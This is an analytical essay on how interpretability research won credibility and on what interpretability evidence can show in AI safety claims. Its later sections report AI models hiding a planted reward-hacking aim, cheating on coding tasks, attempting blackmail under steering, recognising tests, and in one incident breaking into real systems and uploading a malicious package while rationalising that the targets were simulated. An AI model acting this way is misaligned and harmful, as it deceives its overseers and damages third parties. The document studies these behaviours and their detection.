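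Distill reviewed articles on the public website GitHub, where readers could follow the discussion and suggest corrections after publication. In an editorial, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers for its first 12 papers and an average of 23 citations each. Some articles included notebooks that let readers rerun an experiment in their browser. Over 6,000 people opened one, about 3% of those who viewed these articles, so most readers must have judged them by the text and diagrams.

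Distill had a small circle of authors and editors, and their social ties often forced the journal to bring in an independent editor. Editors spent 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article and then had to decide whether to accept it. They stopped this work in July 2021, explaining that they no longer believed a journal made institutions take unusual formats more seriously and that they doubted how well peer review catches errors (Distill, 2021). Critics had also complained about how many of the articles were by the editors. The editors now thought most authors should self-publish after asking colleagues for comments, which they considered faster and more constructive than formal review.

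Nick Cammarata helped to draft that statement, and his essay of October 2026 was published in much the same way, on its own website after early readers had commented. He had cut the 90% estimate at one point, but restored it because those readers wanted a number, even though readers chosen by an author are probably more sympathetic than most.

### Two communities that studied language models

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how two groups came to study the same models separately. When Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, machine learning research focused mostly on image classification. At one of the field's main conferences that year, over three times as many papers referred to the leading computer-vision conference as to any conference on language processing. Olah wanted the name to separate the study of circuits from saliency maps, which critics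 increasingly doubted. The approach was new in computer vision, but in 2021 his group turned to language models, which academic researchers had studied for years with probes, attention maps and experiments on single neurons. Those researchers had held a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and the main language-processing conference had given them their own track in 2020.

Many of the newcomers came from outside natural language processing, and some from outside machine learning. They had joined the field because of arguments that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and many academics did not know it existed. Some of the newcomers opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

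When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, language researchers complained on social media that the newcomers ignored earlier work and tended to "reinvent" tools such as probing. One popular guide credited activation patching to Meng's study of factual recall, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had applied it to neural networks two years earlier. Language researchers had also already argued about attention weights and about controls for probes, so they saw a probe without a baseline as a repeat of a known mistake. But Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the discovery of induction heads excited language researchers because it explained how pairs of attention heads work together, where earlier studies had described heads one at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with using interventions to test attention patterns more often than earlier researchers had.

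Academic researchers have since adopted the newcomers' label, but this is weak evidence that the findings persuaded them. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention other reasons to adopt it, such as students needing advisers and funders needing people to give grants to. Their history is also limited as evidence, because both had worked on the academic side, Wiegreffe as co-author of the reply to Jain and Wallace on attention, and the complaints they quote come from individual posts, which do not show how many people agreed.

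By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey with contributors from both communities, could describe a single field whose standards were still changing. It reports that researchers often accept an interpretability method because its results seem intuitively plausible, without testing it rigorously. Its chart of methods uses different colours for formally published work and work without peer review, so where work is published still matters to at least some readers.

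### What citations and surveys measure

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, come closest to measuring influence directly. They built a graph of 185,384 papers around two leading language-processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2023, and surveyed 138 people in the field. Their category, "interpretability and analysis", includes studies of how models behave as well as what happens inside them.

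Interpretability papers were well cited. A random one from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Most of the citations came from outside the subfield, as they did for other subfields. Papers cited the most influential interpretability work mainly as background. An automatic classification of citations found no strong influence from any interpretability work in 28 of the 50 most-cited papers in other subfields. But among 456 outside papers that did show strong influence, about a third proposed a new method.

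In the survey, 133 of the 138 respondents called interpretability research important. Most thought that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its effect on progress lower than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the research better, or may judge it by the average paper while outsiders see only the famous ones. About 10% of responses to a question about what was missing mentioned the lack of agreement on which methods to trust.

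These results reveal little about the circuits tradition, because the initial set of papers included none from forums, company websites or general machine-learning conferences. They also don't show which evidence persuaded anyone. A researcher can cite a paper without believing it, and the survey had no question about whether a picture, an intervention or a benchmark score had changed anybody's mind. McCabe and Castel's experiments on brain images suggest a better design. Researchers would see the same finding supported by different kinds of evidence and rate how far they believed it. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on interpretability researchers.

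### Changes of mind in the safety community

Only personal accounts show what persuaded the AI safety community. One commenter on LessWrong admitted to a reputation as a "skeptic/hater" of mechanistic interpretability, because much of the early work had looked like "just-so stories". Colleagues then said that this had stopped being true with the circuits articles, and the commenter had "definitely noticed an improvement". The commenter mentions no single experiment and seems to have heard the colleagues' opinion before noticing the improvement.

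Better evidence did not always persuade people that the work was useful. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic wrote that results from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, were a positive surprise overall. They still doubted that the field was close to being useful, because its explanations accounted for too little of what models can do.

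The best-documented change is at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team had once aimed at a nearly complete account of how a network works. In December 2025 the team dropped that aim in favour of its pragmatic policy, and conceded that in a strict sense this meant giving up. The team said it had learned little from six months of work on sparse autoencoders about whether they could make any activation readable, and far more from testing them on practical tasks. Comparisons with simple methods were therefore the evidence that persuaded it. The team may misremember its reasons, but it had published its negative result on harmful requests nine months earlier, which makes its account more credible.

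Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic, thanked the team for changing course openly. He also accused the safety community of a "genius worship culture" centred on Olah, which he said was why the approach had dominated for years. His doubts predated DeepMind's announcement, as he had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, had already argued that support for the field should depend more on its record and less on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers.

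Many readers disagreed with the comment, which surprised Hendrycks. One defender replied that a few people do have far more influence than others, and that sociologists have refuted only the stronger claim that great individuals cause nearly every large change. This reply defends admiring exceptional researchers, but it does not address whether admiration kept people working on a weak method. Some evidence fits that charge. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often sets the agenda for others, as when its sparse autoencoders prompted a rush of follow-up papers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand the inner workings of neural networks, though he says his own time at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has coloured his short history. But the same rush would have occurred if researchers had judged the autoencoder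 results for themselves and found them promising.

Hendrycks and Hiscott base their case on a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. One example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Researchers worked intensively for months to find the parts of the model involved in one task, and those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott sometimes go further than the evidence. They write that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised a model's layers, but this was true of only some methods. They also recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and which Hendrycks has worked on.

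### Philosophers and the press

Hendrycks and Hiscott also objected in principle, arguing that researchers should not expect to understand a large network from its smallest parts, just as meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues reply that this misunderstands what a mechanism is. They argue that biologists find mechanisms in ecosystems, organs and cells, and that no level is more mechanistic than another.

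For these philosophers, a mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts of a system, what they do and how their organisation produces the behaviour. A picture of what activates a neuron shows little of this. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their argument is a good answer to the objection in principle, but the list of disappointing methods needs a different one, because a field can have a sound idea of explanation and still produce few explanations.

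Journalists have tended to pick out a striking number. The Chinese outlet 雷峰网 said in a headline about Cammarata's essay that 99% of neurons were clearly visible, but that figure applied only to one layer of a retrained image classifier. An earlier paper disputing the case for AI safety guidelines exaggerated further, asserting that recent advances "have resolved this issue" of models being black boxes. One forum reader said Anthropic's researchers were not to blame for such claims, pointing out that Olah had told the New York Times that many challenges remained.

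### How well the history of objectivity fits

The categories of Daston, Galison and Porter match several practices in interpretability:

| Practice | Closest ideal | Feared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Composing an image for a neuron, or averaging many activations into one picture | Truth-to-nature | Missing what matters to the neuron because photographs contain so much else |
| Choosing examples by a fixed rule, or randomising a network's weights | Mechanical objectivity | Seeing in a picture what one expected to see |
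| Sorting a neuron's activations by hand, or teaching newcomers "research taste" | Trained judgment | Trusting a procedure that cannot tell a real pattern from an artefact |
| Faithfulness scores and leaderboards with private test data | Trust in numbers | Letting each group choose the results that suit it |

According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, summary statistics can mislead in a young field, and the discovery of cells under the microscope was rigorous without them because the results were so striking. Physicists who looked for "golden events" reasoned in a similar way. The argument is strongest for a result that anyone can find again in new specimens, as microscopists did with cells. It is weaker for the circuit that seemed to store a car feature among dog detectors, which was also striking, because Cammarata never saw another like it.

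Porter's account, that experts adopt numbers when outsiders distrust them, fits this history less well. If it were right, scores should have spread after the forum-based researchers had to face academic reviewers. The large benchmarks of 2025 did come after that, but Bau's group scored neurons automatically in 2017, and Hewitt and Liang measured the selectivity of probes in 2019, when academic researchers were mostly answering one another. Numbers can also help experts who trust one another, for instance by showing whether a claim covers most neurons or a few.

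The practices also don't follow one another in the order of the historians' ideals. Zeiler and Fergus checked their pictures by sliding a grey square across the input images in 2013, at the start of the period. Single neurons still attract attention in 2026, and Cammarata began his argument by reinterpreting the neuron for cats and cars. Many practices fit two ideals at once. Composed images, for example, combine a fixed procedure with a penalty that somebody chose. Sorting a method under one ideal therefore explains little about why people found it convincing.

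The scheme fits worst where interpretability differs most from anatomy. Illustrators struggled to record a specimen accurately, whereas a researcher can copy a network exactly. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, mentions that Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi have called the field "the strange science", since its researchers start with a complete mathematical description and still have to experiment. Many explanations may fit that description, as happened with the XOR network. Ideals about how to depict a specimen offer little help in choosing among them, or in judging experiments that change the specimen.

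### Other explanations for the change

Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, has proposed a different history, summarised by elsiejang1, that draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn held that a science works within a shared framework until unexplained results pile up and cause a crisis. On Sharkey's account, interpretability took its framework from computational neuroscience. A first wave of research studied neurons, until the existence of polysemantic neurons undermined it. A second wave studied directions in superposition, but ran into trouble because nobody could define a feature precisely and because larger autoencoders kept splitting features into finer ones. Sharkey considers DeepMind's negative result of March 2025 the final problem that brought on the crisis.

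This account explains better than the history of objectivity why researchers changed what they studied. It explains less about why they began to ask for controls, which critics demanded in both waves. Sharkey also suggests a third wave based on dividing up a network's weights, a method he helped develop, so he has a stake in the account. If Cammarata is right, the crisis that ended the first wave arose in large part because researchers misread one neuron.

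A simpler explanation is that researchers moved from images to text, and this is probably part of the reason composed images lost their central place. Nobody can look at a neuron in a language model and see a curve, so researchers had to find other evidence. But they were already using other evidence on image classifiers before Olah's group turned to language in 2021, including the randomisation tests, the scores of *Network Dissection* and the experiments that removed marked pixels.

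Cheaper computing made some standards of evidence practical, but critics had to want them first. Comparing BERT with many randomized copies, or explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL, would have been hard to attempt in 2013.

Machine learning's habit of ranking methods on benchmarks is a more likely explanation. Olah's group noticed in 2020 that colleagues from deep learning wanted a benchmark for interpretability, and the forum-based researchers encountered that expectation more often once they began submitting to conferences. Some of the people Mosbach's group surveyed resented this. One held that "extrinsic sociological factors" in AI had determined what counts as useful, and another thought interpretability work was "cool" and needed no further justification.

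Company needs and funding may have mattered too. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. DeepMind's team denies that it adopted practical tests to prove its worth to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Money and careers can explain why so many people took up interpretability, but they don't explain well why a team that had spent much of a year on sparse autoencoders published a result that made the autoencoders look worse than a linear probe.

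## Interpretability evidence in safety claims about AI models

AI companies also use interpretability to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and to investigate harmful things their models have done. They publish some of the results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The strength of evidence needed depends on whether the company claims that something is present in a model or absent from it.

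### Finding something and finding nothing

"This model represents that it is being tested" is a claim of presence, so it needs only one well-supported finding. Researchers mainly have to worry that the finding is a false positive, because missing other things in the same model would not weaken the claim.

To show that a model has no hidden aim, researchers would need a search that would find one in any part of the model, whichever inputs trigger it. Nobody can search a large model that thoroughly, so finding nothing only lowers the probability of a hidden aim. The size of that reduction depends on how often the method misses hidden aims that exist.

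Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and that a method finds 60 of the 100 and never raises a false alarm. All 60 findings are correct, and the 40 misses make no difference to them. But those 40 models are among the 940 in which the method found nothing, so a model with a clean result still has a 4.3% chance of having a hidden aim. Before the test, the chance was 10%. In general, if a share p of models have a hidden aim and the method finds a share d of those, the chance after a clean result is

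p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

| Share of hidden aims found | Correct findings per 1,000 models | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 7.2% |
| 60% | 60 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 90 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.1% |

False alarms do more harm to claims of presence. If the method that finds 60% also flagged 5% of the 900 harmless models, it would add 45 false findings to the 60 true ones, and only 57% of its findings would be correct. Researchers can identify false alarms by testing each finding with controls and interventions, but they cannot follow up a miss because they do not know it happened.

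The calculation also assumes that d is known. Nobody knows d for hidden aims that arise by accident in real models, because nobody has a collection of such models with the aims already identified. The closest substitute is to plant an aim in a model and ask other people to find it.

### The auditing game

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025. Their model had learned that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a later Anthropic paper that reused the model, describes how it catered to these biases and concealed that it was doing so.

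Four teams looked for the problem without knowing what it was. Three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three worked out the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

The result is encouraging, but it does not show how much those tools contributed. The successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the biases, so a text search could lead a team to the answer. A cleaner comparison would give one team only text search and another only the model's internals. Search is a fair baseline for a company auditing its own model, since it has the training data. Search would help less if no document described the model's aim.

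Three successes out of four also give little information about the detection rate d, because all the teams examined the same model with the same planted aim. Estimating d would require testing many models with different planted aims, along with some harmless models to measure false alarms.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it used interpretability to try to answer a narrower question: whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model behaved better than its predecessors in these tests, but it also frequently remarked that it seemed to be in one.

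The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against the developers' intentions, such as deleting files that would incriminate the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of them. Over 80% of its responses included a statement that the scenario looked like a test.

To find where the model represented this, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on its middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Several of the features whose activations on safety tests rose most between the two versions concerned fake or fictional content. On the 100 scenarios, they measured activations only while the model was reading the prompt, so the model's remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise.

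They chose four of these features, added six more that seemed relevant, and calculated four other directions by subtraction. One was the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions in turn.

| Model | Misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0% |
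| Steered away from one of the 14 directions | Mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% |
| Steered away from one of ten random features | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unchanged | About 11% |

All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The random features had a smaller effect and never produced a misaligned action, which is good evidence that the rise in misaligned actions did not come from any strong disturbance. But the control is incomplete, because the researchers gave the random features the same strength as the ten chosen features and scaled the four subtracted directions separately. Random directions can also be too easy a comparison, as Eftekharizadeh's test with scrambled labels showed.

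The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results. Eight misaligned responses in 100 scenarios are also compatible with an underlying rate of about 4% to 15%.

Anthropic considers several explanations for the rise. Recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles, and suppressing that recognition would remove the reminder. The directions may also represent good behaviour along with evaluation awareness, so that steering suppresses both. Anthropic thinks this less likely, because neither the paired prompts nor the texts that activate the features concern good or bad conduct, but could not rule it out. A third possibility is that steering made the model reason less well. In one scenario, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without any of the deliberation that usually comes before such an action.

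The effect also varied with the type of test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the number of misaligned actions from none to one or a few, while Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40% of them. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and when steered it behaved worse than Claude Sonnet 4 in some cases. The final version had therefore probably improved for reasons besides its ability to recognise tests.

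The researchers also checked whether the four original features predicted the model's behaviour without steering, using 1,000 responses from the earlier version. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features separated good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance, and even less well when the researchers used activations from the prompt alone. The features therefore seem to play a small part in ordinary behaviour.

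Together, these experiments make a good case for a claim of presence, namely that the model represents that a scenario may be artificial and that this affects what it does in some tests. They do not show that the model's true rate of misalignment is 8%. That would require a steered model in a test to behave like an unsteered model in real use, but steering may change more than the model's view of the situation. In the model's favour, the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that its behaviour also improved in situations where it had no way to tell a test from ordinary use.

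Anthropic was more cautious about a negative result. It found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed during training, but it described these experiments as far from airtight and did not treat the result as conclusive. In a later system card, for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

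### The Jacobian lens

The Sonnet 4.5 researchers had to choose their directions partly by hand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a more systematic tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

Let h be the residual stream at some layer and position, and let h′ be the residual stream at the final layer, at the same position or a later one. The researchers calculate how much a tiny change in each number in h would change each number in h′, and average the results over many positions in 1,000 texts:

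J = average of ∂h′/∂h

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J, normalise the result and apply the matrix the model uses to score possible next words. The highest-scoring words are the reading. For example, if raising one number in h by 1 usually raises the later score of "fake" by 0.3, and that number is 10, it adds about 3 to the score. Averaging over many texts reduces the influence of any one context, so the reading better reflects what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

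Plausible words from the lens might still not reflect the model's computation, so the researchers tested them by intervening. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the lens gave "soccer" just before the model answered. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

They also tested whether the lens picks out a special part of the model's activations. They split a concept's activation pattern into a part built from a few of the lens's directions, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

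*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, found the experiments on intermediate steps especially convincing. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, for example, a model can first identify France. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate step changed the answer more effectively than swapping the answer itself. This counts against the explanation that swapping "France" works only because its direction resembles the one for "Paris".

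The reviewer's group also reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. Another post, *J-Lens*, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. That failure might be due to a weakness in the method or the limits of a much smaller model.

### Hidden aims and a blackmail test

The test most relevant to safety work reused the model from the auditing game. The researchers applied the lens at the start of the model's responses and looked for "reward" and "bias" among the 25 highest-scoring words. The words appeared even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the planted objective. The logit lens, an older and simpler method that leaves out J, found neither word.

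This is strong evidence that the lens can pick up a trace of a planted aim, and it includes a comparison with a simple baseline. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice "reward" among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat". The reviewer was impressed, but warned that training a model on a narrow subject can make it represent that subject all the time. If so, accidental aims in ordinary models may be harder to find.

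A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared often in its readings and hardly ever in those of a comparison model. But the words were already common when the model had been trained only on invented documents about cheating, before rewards taught it to cheat. They could therefore partly reflect the content of those documents, as well as any disposition to cheat.

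The researchers also returned to evaluation awareness, using a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They removed the directions for about 30 words and word fragments related to testing, such as "fictional" and "simulation". The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses that mentioned a test then fell from 71% to 3%, and the number that attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180.

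The reviewer considered this result confounded. Removing those directions makes the model less likely to write "this is a test", and that omission alone may change how the response continues. The experiment shows that the directions affect behaviour, but not whether the effect comes from the model recognising the test internally or from writing that recognition down. In most responses, the model still refused to blackmail anyone, usually for ethical reasons.

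None of this would support a claim that a model has no hidden aim. The lens detects only concepts that a single token can express, and the part of the activations it describes accounts for at most 10% of their variation. The paper explicitly does not claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through that part. The reviewer judged the lens useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them.

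A commenter on the review tested a published version of the lens on a smaller Qwen model whose hidden behaviour was known. The lens scored 0.746 as a detector, while a method based only on word counts in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

### Investigating a real incident

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

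In July, Anthropic had concluded from such statements that the models believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said. The investigators now wanted to check another claim of presence, that Claude Mythos 5 had also represented, without writing it down, that the systems might be real.

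Their first tests examined the model's behavior, not its internals. Separate copies of the model, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. In reruns, stronger signs of a real system made the model more likely to write that the target might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. An unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. These results support Anthropic's conclusion that the model was biased in how it read the evidence.

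The investigators then used two interpretability tools. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. When the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated, activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" occurred at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The other tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in sentences. For 44 of the 234 steps (19%) in which the model called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real.

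The first comparison has a control, but the difference is small and could come from uncertainty about something else. Interpreting the 19% requires knowing how often the descriptions mention real surroundings when a model is in a simulation. The tool can also invent details. Anthropic called the internal evidence inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive.

The descriptions were also ambiguous when the investigators questioned the model about what it was doing. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless (4%), the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, for example "building a justification for continuing". Such wording might reveal a motive, or it might only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated.

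For another model in the assessment, the investigators compared two kinds of answer to try to rule out the harmless interpretation. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and never reliably in answers in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped. The comparison would be weak if there were few answers of the second kind. With only 15, for example, a signal that occurred at the same rate in both kinds would be absent from all 15 about half the time.

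Anthropic trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, though both can mislead. Interpretability supported a conclusion that rested mainly on other evidence. Neither interpretability nor any other check before release had warned Anthropic of misalignment this severe, so a clean audit would have been weak evidence that these models had no such tendency.

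### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

The cases above, together with the earlier experiments on pictures, probes and interventions, suggest the following limits.

| Evidence | Strongest safety claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures or top examples for a neuron or feature | This part responds to something worth investigating | Whether the label fits other inputs, and whether the model uses the part |
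| A probe that beats suitable controls on new data | The model's activations distinguish tests from real use in situations like those sampled | Whether the distinction affects behaviour |
| Steering or ablation with matched controls | Changing this representation changes behaviour in these scenarios | How much it matters when nobody intervenes |
| An intervention, together with activations that predict unsteered behaviour | The representation probably contributes to ordinary behaviour | Other causes, and situations outside the sample |
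| Words or sentences generated from activations | The model may have represented this at this point | Whether the description is true, which needs independent tests |
| Success at finding many different planted aims, by people who did not know them | This method finds a known share of aims planted in this way | Whether aims that arise by accident are as easy to find |
| An audit that finds nothing, with an unknown detection rate | These tests found no problem | Whether there is a problem |

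The table does not rank the evidence by general quality, because how useful evidence is depends on the claim it supports. A probe may be enough to build a monitor, and a detailed study of one circuit may reveal nothing about a hidden aim elsewhere in the model.

### How reliable could such tests become?

In 2025, Amodei made the most prominent case for expecting much more from interpretability. He wanted a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive and weaknesses that users could exploit. He hoped developers would use it as doctors use MRI scans, both to diagnose problems and to check whether treatment had worked. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei thought a sophisticated and reliable test was likely within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive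 first.

He argued mainly that behaviour is unreliable evidence about deception, since a deceptive model would try to behave well. He compared relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. This is a strong reason to look inside models, but it does not show that the methods for looking will be reliable. "Most" is also a modest standard for claiming that a model has no hidden aims, since a method that finds only 60% of them would meet it.

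Neel Nanda was less hopeful. He argued the same year that interpretability was unlikely to become a highly reliable detector of deception, and that developers should treat it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, alongside tests of behaviour and monitoring of models in use. On this view, a method that misses a lot can still be worth having if other methods catch some of what it misses.

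A second layer adds more when it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose two methods each find 60 of the 100 hidden aims in the earlier example. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 16, and the chance of a hidden aim falls from 4.3% after one clean result to 1.7% after two. If they miss the same 40, the chance stays at 4.3%.

Two interpretability methods may share a weakness, although interpretability and behavioural tests may well have different ones. In a possible example from the reviewer of the Jacobian lens, the lens and natural language autoencoders agreed fairly well on when a model recognised a test, but both may depend on how the model represents its vocabulary, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods. The reviewer still thought it useful to have several unreliable techniques that could check one another, and saw tools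 like the lens as a backup to reading a model's written reasoning.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* examines whether understanding models makes them safer. It holds that standard safety training and adversarial testing are not robust against problems such as deception, which agrees with Amodei's premise. But it finds it unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable and sufficient for these problems. It lists false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of using these methods, and it treats interpretability as one methodology among many.

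In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

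One reason for the shift is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A second reason is that models have done things that called for an investigation, including the break-ins of 2026.

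Interpretability is well suited to investigating why a model did something, because investigators already know what it did, can rerun it from the same point, and need evidence that a particular cause was present. Monitoring is harder because, although people can check each alarm, the absence of an alarm is reassuring only if someone has measured how often the monitor misses problems. Lindsey therefore calls for evaluating monitors that read activations, as well as improving and deploying them.
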